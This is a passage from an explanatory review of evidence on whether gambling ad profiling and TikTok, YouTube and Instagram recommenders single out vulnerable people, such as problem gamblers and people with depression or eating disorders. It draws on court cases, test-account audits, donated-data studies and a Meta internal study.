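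A browser extension could log the ads people see, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on participants' memory. The Australian Ad Observatory, an academic project, collects Facebook ads from volunteers in this way. Adding a standard questionnaire on gambling problems would let researchers link those problems to the ads people see. But if 1% of people have a gambling problem, a panel the size of the American one would include only one or two of them, so researchers would have to recruit through treatment services or gambling sites. They would also need a comparison group of people who bet just as often without losing control.

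### What Sky Bet's models looked for

When a company deliberately profiles its customers, it leaves records that a court can order it to disclose. Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online bookmaker, had to disclose such records after a customer, anonymised in court as RTM, sued it over its use of his data between 2017 and 2019. He describes himself as a recovering gambling addict and reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years (Decision Marketing, *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*).

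The evidence showed that the company kept around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Its marketing staff used them to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer is likely to do next. One model estimated whether someone who bet on sports before matches would also bet during them, so the company could encourage the most receptive customers. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. A third flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so the company could improve its offers to them.

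In January 2025, the High Court ruled for RTM. Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes the judge describing "something of a continuous feedback loop using customers' responses" to marketing. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm. A separate system stopped marketing to customers who showed signs of risk, but it never flagged RTM strongly enough to do so. The judge found that its financial thresholds were too high for a man of RTM's modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

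None of the marketing models described in these accounts was designed to find addicts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, had reprimanded the company in September 2024 for sharing customers' data through advertising cookies without consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. The company deliberately looked for people who would bet more, and a man who could not stop betting matched that description. The case is therefore more like learned targeting than the phrase "deliberate profiling" suggests, because in both, selecting people by a commercial measure also selects vulnerable people, even though nobody asked the system to find them.

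The main difference is that people at the company chose what to predict and could read the results. An employee who sees a flag for abnormally high activity can ask whether the customer needs an offer or a warning. A feed that ranks items by thousands of past clicks may treat the same customers similarly without producing a flag that anyone could question.

On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal set aside the High Court's ruling that RTM's addiction prevented him from giving valid consent to cookies, profiling and marketing (*RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). The Court of Appeal decided that the test of consent is objective. A company has to prove that the customer clearly indicated agreement and that the consent was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to this test.

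The appeal judges also held that the High Court was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalized marketing. They held that profiling him for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, and sent the case back to the High Court. In SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026), a spokesperson for the owner, Flutter, called the decision very important for the wider industry. According to IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, the judgment also contains warnings about fairness when companies process vulnerable people's data.

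RTM appealed again, and the UK Supreme Court granted permission in part on 28 September 2026, according to its case page for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The questions he raised include whether consent has a subjective element. The outcome will affect what gambling companies may do with such data, but the appeals concern consent and procedure more than what the company's models predicted. The case also documents only one customer of one company, so it cannot show how often such models single out people with a gambling problem.

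### From betting sites to advertising platforms

*Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (Christl, 2022), commissioned by the British campaign group Clean Up Gambling, investigated the data that flowed between Sky Betting and Gaming and other companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Adobe. According to Decision Marketing, the regulator later found that a pixel on the Sky Bet website (a small piece of code that reports visits to another company) had enabled about 40 third-party marketing cookies without valid consent.

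Data flows like these could connect a bookmaker's deliberate profiling to the way a platform learns whom to show ads. Suppose a betting site reports every deposit to an advertising platform and asks it to find more people who will make one. One customer deposits £20 every night, and another deposits £20 once a year for the Grand National horse race. The platform would receive 365 deposit reports about the first customer for every one about the second. A model trained to produce deposits would therefore learn mostly from the habits of people like the first customer, and the platform would then show the site's ads to people with similar habits who have never visited it.

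Whether this happens depends on details that outsiders rarely see, such as whether the platform counts every deposit or only a customer's first. If it counts only the first, the two customers count equally, and favouring people who gamble compulsively improves the model's results much less. A record that a betting site's data reached Facebook isn't enough to show whether this happens. An investigator would also need the advertiser's campaign settings and the platform's predictions for people with and without a gambling problem.

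## Test accounts that imitate vulnerable users

Studies of feeds avoid a problem that complicates studies of ads, because no advertiser chooses who sees ordinary recommended videos. Researchers can also define the user by opening new accounts, giving each one an age and a country, and having it follow a script, such as watching sad videos twice and skipping everything else. They run control accounts at the same time with a neutral script. If the feeds differ by more than chance would explain, the platform must be responding to the script.

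Most audits of this kind have examined TikTok's For You feed, which recommends videos to new users before they have followed anyone.

### Accounts that linger on sad videos

In an early investigation in 2021, the Wall Street Journal documented how TikTok led teenage users into "rabbit holes" of eating-disorder and depressive videos, according to Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023).

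Amnesty International and its technical partners then ran a test with control groups. They set up 40 automated accounts registered to 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya, and ran each for just under an hour a day over ten days. The accounts never liked, searched, commented or followed, and they watched a video twice only if its description contained a word from a list. The table shows how much of the American accounts' feeds related to mental health, judging by the same kind of words.

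| What the accounts rewatched | Mental-health videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Videos matching 150 mental-health terms | Peaked at 40–55% between days five and eight |
| The same, then only 64 terms linked to depression and self-harm | A similar peak, then a decline after day five |
| Videos matching the 150 terms or 480 general terms, such as pets and travel | Under 1% |
| Videos matching the 480 general terms only | 2–4% in three of five accounts |

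Rewatching alone was therefore enough to fill a feed with mental-health videos, but only when the account rewatched little else. Accounts with mixed interests saw hardly any. Amnesty International attributes this to the much larger supply of pet and travel videos, which led these accounts to rewatch more of them than sad videos. A teenager who watches both football clips and sad videos may resemble the mixed accounts more than the ones that rewatched mostly sad videos.

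The second group tested whether a feed becomes more extreme once a user prefers extreme material. By this measure, feeds in the United States did not. Fewer than 1% of the videos recommended to four of the five accounts matched the narrower list, so the accounts found little to rewatch and their feeds shifted to other subjects. However, the scripts would have missed some of the most extreme videos because they had no hashtags that revealed their content.

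Three reviewers also judged each of 540 videos shown to four of the accounts that lingered on mental-health content. The share they considered potentially harmful rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth. Of the 147 videos they considered potentially harmful, 68 described someone's experience of anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticizing it. Another 15 glamorized or trivialized such problems, and five encouraged or explained suicide or self-harm, or mentioned plans for it. The researchers included the 68 descriptions of personal experience because they worried about the effect of seeing many such videos in a row. Counting those videos as harmless or even helpful would roughly halve the total.

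Researchers also operated three accounts by hand, one each in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. These feeds changed within about 20 minutes, compared with four to five hours for the automated accounts, probably because a person can recognize sad music or on-screen text that a word list misses. In letters to Amnesty International, TikTok cited its ban on content that promotes suicide or self-harm and said it would assess its own effects on children's rights.

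Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reported similar results two years later. In July and August 2025, a researcher ran three accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France and rewatched videos about sadness or mental health. Within 20 minutes, almost everything in the feeds was about mental health. Within three hours, all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

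The same project used 12 automated accounts, most of which replayed parts of one hand-run account's viewing history and then collected recommendations. When rewatched sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, the share of sad recommendations rose to 16%. The histories also included videos that the researcher had skipped, so any system that recommends more of what people rewatch would produce some increase. Self-harm videos increased less, possibly because TikTok restricts them more.

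TikTok did not comment on these findings before publication. It had told EU regulators that it tries to prevent "concentrated content" on topics such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty International found no sign of such efforts in the feeds of the three manually run accounts.

### Searching for help

Someone who looks up depression may want comfort, advice or company in their misery. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested whether TikTok responds to the difference. They ran 30 new American accounts for the first seven days of January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for phrases such as "depression help." All of them watched some of the results, then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. A language model recognized mental-health videos as they appeared,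 and each account followed one of three scripts:

| Script | Time spent on each video | Mental-health share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | About 32 seconds if it concerned mental health, 7 if not | About 45% |
| Passive | 6 to 8 seconds, whatever the subject | 16–20% |
| Avoidant | About 7 seconds if it concerned mental health, 32 if not | 11–13% |

Spending 25 extra seconds on the relevant videos therefore made far more difference than the wording of the search, though the wording did affect what kind of mental-health videos appeared. Among engaged accounts, those that had searched for help still received some potentially harmful videos, but they received more supportive ones. Those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones.

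Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect on recommendations even if the user avoids the subject afterwards, but their design cannot establish this because every account searched for depression or mental health. Without accounts that had never searched, it is impossible to know how many videos on these subjects a new user would have received anyway. The avoidant accounts also stayed on each unwanted video for seven seconds while the software classified it. A person avoiding the subject could swipe away sooner, which would give the recommender a clearer signal.

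In a second audit, searching had no lasting effect on the feed. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with declared ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. In April 2026, the accounts scrolled, searched for terms related to harms such as eating disorders or gambling, and scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, but the share of harmful content in the feed returned to its earlier level afterwards. The accounts paused for no more than a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok almost no sign of interest in what they had found. Together, the two audits suggest that a search affects the feed mainly if the user goes on to watch.

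The effect also appears outside TikTok. Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025), in *#BigTech @Minors*, tested YouTube and Instagram as well. Accounts that behaved like struggling adolescents received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than accounts that behaved like other adolescents.

Declaring that a user is a child seems to offer little protection. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found only minimal differences between what TikTok showed youth and adult accounts, although they describe these results as preliminary.

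### Dieting videos and a telling username

In most of these audits, the accounts showed an interest in mental health by watching videos about it. *Deadly by Design* (2022), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, also tested a less direct cue, the username. Researchers opened two TikTok accounts in each of four English-speaking countries, all registered as 13-year-olds. One account in each pair had an ordinary female username, and the other's username included "loseweight," because some people with eating disorders choose such names. For 30 minutes, the researchers liked each video about body image, mental health or eating disorders and watched it for ten seconds. They skipped all other videos.

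The accounts with "loseweight" in their names received 109 videos about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, compared with 35 for the other accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded that TikTok "identifies the user's vulnerability and capitalizes on it." The full counts do not fit that explanation, which would be direct evidence of learned targeting if true.

| Videos about | Ordinary usernames | "loseweight" usernames |
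|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image, including dieting | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |

Videos about body image and eating disorders fell from 116 to 52, and almost the entire increase in harmful videos concerned self-harm and suicide. If the system had treated the username as a sign of worry about weight, it should have recommended more videos about weight. A more likely explanation is that some of the "loseweight" accounts happened to receive sad videos early on, and the researchers' likes then led to more of them. With only four accounts of each kind, one or two such feeds could produce most of the difference. The researchers also classified recovery and educational videos about eating disorders or self-harm as harmful, since they could not always determine the intent.

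TikTok later gave users a way to reset what the feed had learned about them, one of several changes the group lists in *CCDH pressured TikTok into action*. In June 2025, TikTok blocked searches for #SkinnyTok, a hashtag for videos about extreme thinness. Little (2026), in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*, reports that the feed still sent such videos to a test account run by the campaign group Media Matters. This shows that the block left gaps, but one account cannot show how common they are.

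The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) examined YouTube's "Up Next" panel, which suggests what to watch after the current video. According to CBS News, researchers made 100 searches from a test profile of a 13-year-old American girl, using terms popular among people with eating disorders, and recorded the top ten suggestions each time. Of the 1,000 suggestions, 638 concerned eating disorders or weight loss, and about one in three promoted or contained harmful eating-disorder content. A 2025 report with the same title repeated the test with an Irish profile and found 33 harmful videos among 100 suggestions.

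These suggestions may be weak evidence of what YouTube learns about people. The tests imitated someone watching such a video for the first time, and YouTube could have chosen similar videos to follow it without knowing or predicting anything about the viewer. The danger to a real child would be the same either way.

By 2026, the harmful share of YouTube's suggestions had fallen to one in nine, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). In the British part of the test, researchers watched ten videos about dieting and body image and examined the next 100 suggestions, Citi Newsroom reports. One in ten was harmful, down from one in four in 2024. YouTube called users' safety its "top priority" (Howse, 2026, *YouTube calls safety ‘top priority’ after study into child eating-disorder content*). The group credits regulation in the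 EU and the UK, but results were similar in the United States, so if regulation was the cause, it must have led YouTube to make changes there too. The decline shows that a platform can greatly reduce such recommendations while still personalizing its suggestions.

### How reliable the numbers are

Two accounts with identical scripts can receive very different feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits in January and February 2025 and found that the hashtags in two such feeds overlapped by 10% on average, compared with 35% in a study published in 2022. In Amnesty's 2023 test, five American accounts rewatched videos matching the full list of mental-health terms. Most of them had days when over 60% of their feed concerned mental health, but one never reached 45%. Because results vary this much between accounts, a test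 with five accounts has an effective sample size closer to five than to the thousands of videos it collects.

Results also go out of date. The earlier audits found that following a creator influenced TikTok's feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching now had the strongest effect. They also found that TikTok's records omitted most of the likes and follows their accounts had made through its website, so a script that relies on those actions may send no signal. TikTok banned 20 of their accounts during or after the study and disabled nine of Amnesty's 20 Kenyan accounts before they finished, so the accounts that survive to the end of an audit may not be typical.

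Coding is a further source of error. Saffari and Pierri compared their best language model's judgements with those of native speakers on 300 videos. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model's agreement with the annotators had a kappa of 0.42. If the model and the annotators each labeled a third of videos harmful, they would agree on 56% of videos by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean that they disagreed on about one video in four. Sending the model whole videos instead of eight still frames raised the estimated harm rates by 3 to 12 percentage points.

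Definitions of harm differ even more than judgements do. When their test accounts for 19-year-old Italians made no searches, Saffari and Pierri classified almost half of the videos shown as harmful. Of the 13 kinds of harm on their list, the most common was sexually suggestive content, which Amnesty's list did not include. Comparing scripts within one audit is safer than comparing audits, because the same errors affect each script.

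### From test accounts to people

Strümke and colleagues imagined a depressed user who lingers on hopeless posts and so receives more of them. The audits confirm that TikTok responds to lingering in this way. They don't show whether depressed people linger on such posts more than others do, because the test accounts were scripted to linger. If depressed people don't linger more, a feed could respond strongly to lingering and still show them no more sad videos than anyone else.

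The difference between real groups of users depends on how many people in each group behave like the scripted accounts. As an invented example, suppose 40% of depressed users linger on sad videos and 10% of other users do. Suppose also that sad videos fill 45% of the feed for those who linger and 15% for those who don't, which is close to what Jamie's engaged and passive accounts saw. Sad videos would then make up an average of 27% of depressed users' feeds and 18% of other users' feeds. That is a 1.5-fold difference between the groups, compared with a threefold difference between the scripts.

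A script keeps watching when a person might get tired or decide to stop. *AutoLike* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the actions that steer a TikTok feed most efficiently towards sad mental-health videos. This method can show how far a feed can be pushed, but few people would push it so consistently. On the other hand, people also like, save and share videos, which could change a feed faster than a script that interacts less.

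Of the five claims in the Las Vegas example, the audits best support the claim that recommenders respond to behaviour linked to a vulnerability. TikTok shows an account a larger share of mental-health videos when the account lingers on them, without an advertiser's involvement or a request from the user. But the accounts in these tests signalled depression directly, by watching videos about it. The username test was the only clear attempt to use an indirect cue, and it did not show that TikTok had recognised what the cue meant.

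The evidence indicates that vulnerable people will see more harmful videos if they linger on them more than others do. Only records from real users can show whether they do. Researchers studying eating disorders have begun to collect such records from volunteers.

A recommender could produce all of these results without an internal representation of depression. When Mosnar and colleagues had accounts rewatch videos about films, food, pets and jokes, the share of such videos in their feeds also rose steadily. A rule that recommends more of whatever held someone's attention would explain both results. Researchers could test whether TikTok detects depression itself by imitating other habits that are more common among depressed people, such as late-night use, while avoiding sad videos, and checking whether sad videos appeared anyway.

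Test accounts cannot show that a feed exploits users or makes them more vulnerable, because the accounts have no condition that a video could make worse. Amnesty International relied on interviews for evidence of these effects. A 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, whom the researchers called Luis, said that about 80% of his feed related to mental health when he felt low. He said the sad videos kept coming after his mood had lifted, and "that messes me up." His experience suggests that a feed can prolong a passing low mood by continuing to respond to what someone watched during it, but one person's recollection cannot show how often this happens or whether the videos affected the course of his illness.

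## What people with eating disorders and body dissatisfaction are shown

To learn who lingers on harmful videos, researchers need records from people whose health they know something about. TikTok users can download a list of the videos the platform has delivered to them, and some have given these lists to researchers, a practice called data donation. The lists reflect real habits and years of earlier use, and researchers can use a questionnaire to ask about diagnoses. Researchers cannot tell from this data what feed the same person would have had without the illness, so they have to compare different people.

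### A month of TikTok videos

Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. They estimated how much more likely four kinds of video were to appear in the feed of someone with an eating disorder than in a control's feed: appearance-oriented, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" videos, which resemble material that promotes anorexia. A psychotherapist's newsletter, *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, quotes the results.

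| Type of video | Increase over controls' feeds | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance-oriented | +146% | 2.5 times |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 times |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 times |
| Toxic | +4343% | 44 times |

An increase of 4343% means 44 times as many, not "over 4,000 times more," as Michigan State University's *Ask the expert* (2026) puts it. Even the correct ratio can mislead, because toxic videos are rare. The same research group later counted pro-eating-disorder videos in the feeds of 42 people, 76% of whom had anorexia, so they are probably the same volunteers as in the earlier study. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that these videos made up a mean of 1.2% of participants' feeds, but the median was only 0.3%, because one person's feed reached 20%. The median participant received 13.5 of them in a month, or about one every two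 days. If 1.2% is 44 times the controls' share, roughly one in every 3,700 videos the controls saw was pro-eating-disorder. This estimate is rough because the two studies identified the videos differently.

Both studies relied on hashtags. The 2024 study used a fixed list, which misses videos with no tags or deliberately misspelled ones. Hashtags can also make a harmless video look toxic. About a quarter of the videos in the 2026 study carried both recovery and pro-disorder tags, so some of the "toxic" videos in the 2024 study may have been recovery posts.

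Heavier use does not explain the differences. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the field, that the two groups in the 2024 study used TikTok for statistically identical amounts of time. However, those with eating disorders found it substantially harder to stop, and they compared their appearance with that of people on TikTok more often. The group averages for these comparisons were 0.86 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 0.86). If such comparisons follow a bell curve, the average person with an eating disorder made them more often than about 80% of the controls.

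The 2024 study also linked a stronger bias towards the four kinds of video with more severe symptoms. The 2026 study found no such link for pro-disorder videos among its 42 participants, all of whom had an eating disorder. With so few people, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.41 or more. If the 2024 analysis pooled both groups, its correlation may largely reflect the difference between people with and without a disorder.

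### Much more exposure, slightly more liking

People with eating disorders were much more likely to receive dieting videos but only slightly more likely to engage with them actively, for instance by pressing "like". In their review, Griffiths and colleagues infer that the feed responds more to passive signals, such as watch time, than to explicit approval.

Watch time and likes can diverge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a woman with anorexia watches dieting videos for 24 seconds on average and likes 3% of them, while another woman watches for six seconds and likes 2.5%. A feed that ranked only by predicted likes would score a dieting video 1.2 times as high for the woman with anorexia, while one that ranked only by seconds watched would score it four times as high. The second feed would show her far more dieting videos without her asking for them, and not liking them would hardly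 help.

The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the like counts alone. A small difference in liking can grow if each round of recommendations leads to more likes, and those likes lead to more recommendations. A 20% advantage per round compounds to a 4.3-fold difference after eight rounds, about as large as the one for dieting videos. Participants may also have liked, searched and followed more freely before the month of data they donated. And some people may want such videos but be too ashamed to like them.

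Test accounts provide better evidence that watching is enough to shape a feed, since TikTok filled their feeds with sad videos after they rewatched such videos without liking any. Measuring how long people with eating disorders watch each kind of video would help show whether the same happens to real users. The University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* lists "examination of time-based variables" among its plans for such data.

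Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, asked 230 undergraduates about their symptoms, their TikTok activity and how often they compared themselves with people they thought looked better. The students also classified their last 20 recommended videos, according to an article on Nordot. Those who engaged more with videos about appearance and eating were recommended more of them. Students with a larger share of these recommendations compared themselves more often, and those who compared themselves more often had more severe symptoms. Neither average screen time nor a general tendency to engage actively with videos was related to symptoms.

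Dondzilo and colleagues tested a chain in which engagement leads to later recommendations, which then worsen symptoms. Their result is sometimes taken as evidence for that order, but they measured every link at the same time. The data could also fit a chain that starts with the illness, in which a student with severe symptoms compares herself with others more, watches more videos about bodies, and is then recommended more of them. The students' symptoms may also have affected which videos they classified as being about appearance.

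### What Meta found on Instagram

Meta's internal researchers warned in March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page, where an algorithm selects photos and videos, could send users deep into harmful content. Their research is described in an article that the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) placed on record.

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* revealed a later internal Meta study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle carries a fuller version of the story under the same headline. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined samples of what those teenagers saw over three months, looking for posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged people's body types, or concerned disordered eating or negative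 body image.

Such "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. These 223 were 19% of the group, but they would have received 43% of this content if all the teenagers saw the same number of posts. Other troubling material, which Meta classifies under headings such as "risky behavior" and "suffering", made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers.

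Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of cause and effect, and that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking such posts out. The survey asked how teenagers felt after using Instagram, so seeing more of these posts could itself have put someone in the dissatisfied group. The study therefore does not show that the 223 were vulnerable before Instagram showed them the posts. Reuters also does not report how many of the posts were recommended and how many came from accounts the teenagers followed.

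Meta's screening tools, built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had only recently started building a detector for such content. Engineers therefore had few labels they could have used to deliberately direct these posts to particular teenagers, though a ranking model can do this without them.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research was proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025. His quoted reply does not address why dissatisfied teenagers saw three times as much body-focused content. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, considered its methods robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram was profiling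 vulnerable teenagers and feeding them more harmful content. The study shows that the dissatisfied group saw more of it, but profiling is only one possible reason.

### Recovery videos and their neighbours

People who want to recover from an eating disorder often look for others doing the same. To see what they find, Griffiths and colleagues examined 250 TikTok posts in June 2025, the top 25 under each of ten recovery hashtags. Half contained material that reinforced disordered eating, such as before-and-after pictures, calorie counts or a description of starvation as euphoric. Many posts encouraged recovery, and some did both.

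The 42 participants' feeds contained the same mixture, with TikTok delivering an average of 139 recovery videos and 39 pro-disorder videos to each person in a month. People who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more pro-disorder videos. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both counts put the participants in exactly the same order. It was still 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos each person received.

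A recommender that groups videos by their audiences could easily produce this result. If people with anorexia watch both a video about eating a feared food and a video about avoiding it, the system will treat the two as similar, although they give opposite advice. The participants may also have looked for both, since someone can want to recover one day and to lose weight the next. Griffiths and colleagues did not examine which videos came first, so their study cannot show that recovery videos lead to harmful ones.

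Interviewees do describe that order. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with young adults in the UK who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. One thought she had liked a video about recovery, and she then began to receive videos about disordered eating and couldn't stop them. Another said her recommendations alternated between recovery and weight loss. She knew that watching the videos would bring more of them but found them too compelling to scroll past.

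Several participants used TikTok's "not interested" button, with limited success. One woman said that whenever such a video appeared, she was tempted to look at the account that posted it, and hated herself when she did. Sometimes she pressed the button afterwards. Parnell and colleagues suggest that visiting these accounts may have signalled interest and so cancelled out her request. This is a guess about TikTok's ranking, but if it is right, controls like this one may fail people who keep looking at what they have asked not to see.

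The paper analyses interviews with 17 women, most of whom had experience of anorexia. Of the 30 people interviewed, only these 17 discussed TikTok's effects on their mental health, so their accounts can't show how common these experiences are. Parnell and colleagues also note that users' perceptions are not definitive evidence of how the algorithm works.

### Dieting ads after eating-disorder posts

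Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had current or past eating disorders. Some said that dieting and fitness ads "bombarded" them after they engaged with eating-disorder material on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. The university announced the research in 2026, but the interviews may be older, because *Mental Health and the Libertarian Structures of Social Media Platforms* (Saukko, 2022), by the same lead author, had already presented findings from 31 such interviews. Beat, a British charity for people with eating disorders, has received similar complaints about triggering ads.

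In research on eating disorders, these complaints come closest to the Las Vegas example. A person reads about an illness that makes weight loss dangerous for her, and the system shows her diet ads. Learned ad delivery could cause this if people who look at eating-disorder posts often click on diet ads. An advertiser could also cause it by choosing an audience interested in food and fitness. Or people may remember diet ads selectively, as gamblers may have done when they reported seeing betting ads. A log like the one from the Facebook panel could help distinguish these explanations.

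Participants in the Loughborough interviews also described benefits. Many found body-positive messages and practical advice about recovery, and some changed what their feeds showed them by blocking accounts and seeking out supportive ones.

### Does exposure make people worse?

Experiments show that some of these videos can cause short-term harm. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 articles, describes two experiments in which videos about eating produced effects ranging from greater preoccupation with weight and shape to urges to vomit. In other experiments, participants were less satisfied with their bodies after watching videos that promoted anorexia or thinness. Most participants were young women without a diagnosis, and the researchers chose the videos, so these studies measured brief reactions rather than the effect of months of personalized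 recommendations.

Griffiths and colleagues review two of the few studies that have followed TikTok users over time. One surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found that neither TikTok use nor body image predicted later changes in the other. But the girls reported their own use, which is a poor measure of what they watched, and the study had too few participants to detect most effects of realistic size. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that TikTok is harmless.

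The other study followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, and both symptoms and engagement rose over time. The analysis did not separate differences between people from changes within one person. A student with severe symptoms may watch more of these videos than her roommate every week. To test whether the videos make her worse, researchers have to check whether her symptoms increase after weeks in which she sees more of them than usual. The Melbourne group has begun a study that could address this by following users for six months, according to NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*.

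Research on overall TikTok use is mixed. Kruger and colleagues found that most studies linked TikTok with poorer body image, but one found no association with disordered eating among adolescents, and another linked TikTok use to higher body esteem among medical students. They also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant association between using short-video platforms and body image. What people watch seems to matter more than how long they spend on the app, which fits the donated data, where the two groups used TikTok equally.

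### Illness, attention or seeking

There are three possible explanations for these findings. The system might detect the illness, it might recommend more of whatever holds a user's attention without detecting anything about health, or people with eating disorders might seek out the content themselves.

None of these studies compared people with anorexia to healthy people who had shown the same visible interest in dieting, so none tested whether the recommenders detect illness. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* suggests that people received the videos before they had indicated a preference, but one month of data from established accounts cannot show that, and people can pay attention to a video without liking it. The evidence therefore gives no particular reason to think that TikTok or Instagram represents eating disorders internally, though it doesn't rule this out.

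Part of the pattern certainly arises because people seek this content out. One of Parnell's participants described clicking on profiles to look for photos of people when they were underweight. In NEDA's survey, the *Social Media Community Report* (2026), people who said that social media had triggered eating-disorder thoughts or behaviour were more than four times as likely as others to have joined a private group about dieting or "thinspiration", images meant to inspire weight loss. A recommender did not make them join, although it may have introduced them to the subject.

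But deliberate seeking cannot easily explain why people keep receiving videos they have tried to avoid. In the same survey, the triggered group spent almost the same amount of time online as the others but was twice as likely to find body-focused content difficult to avoid when they tried. One respondent had blocked such content and still saw it in her feed. The small difference in liking is also some evidence against deliberate seeking, though shame about pressing "like" weakens it.

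Attention explains the most findings with the fewest assumptions. It accounts for large differences in exposure alongside small differences in liking, for feeds that mix recovery content with content that works against recovery, and for the failure of requests to see less. It also fits the test-account results on lingering. The evidence lacks a direct measurement of whether people with eating disorders watch dieting videos for longer than other people. Parnell and colleagues cite research suggesting that food-related images capture the attention of people with anorexia, but they did not test this in their interviews.

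If the illness makes people watch related content for longer, a system that optimizes for watch time will show them more of it. Watch time then serves as a proxy for the illness, and the system learns to target it even though it has no representation of anorexia. The choice between the explanations matters less to the person using the app than to an engineer who wants to fix the system, because deleting a hidden "anorexia" signal would achieve nothing if the system used only watch time.

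Watch time doesn't show whether someone is watching out of compulsion or interest. A woman who can't stop comparing a stranger's meals with her own leaves the same record as one who likes to cook. One person can also have both reasons at once. In *Impact Ambivalence* (2023), people with eating disorders described food videos that supported their recovery and worsened their disorder in the same viewing.

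When someone watches compulsively, the feed gives her more of what she is trying to avoid, because each video she fails to skip makes another more likely. If she watches out of interest, the feed gives her what she wants, but her illness may have shaped what she wants. Beat points out that looking for harmful content can itself be a symptom. Someone who wants advice on eating less may be harmed more by a steady supply of it than someone who watches with dread, because she is more likely to follow it. In the experiments that found lower body satisfaction, participants were assigned videos, so the harm did not depend on their having wanted to watch.

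## Whether health conditions can be inferred from behaviour data

Watch time alone could explain what people with eating disorders see on TikTok, so the donated feeds don't show whether a recommender could recognize an illness if that improved its predictions. It could do so only if its data contained information about the illness. Researchers have measured how much posts, phone use and viewing logs reveal about health by training models to identify people whose diagnoses or symptoms they already knew.

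### Depression in Facebook posts

In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues analysed data from 683 patients recruited in a city hospital's emergency department who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Of these patients, 114 had a diagnosis of depression, and the model predicted it using only what they had written before the diagnosis. People who were later diagnosed wrote more about tears, pain and hospitals, and used "I" and "me" more often.

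Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects a condition that most people don't have. As Eichstaedt explained in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*, if 15% of patients were depressed, a program that called nobody depressed would be right 85% of the time. Researchers instead use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

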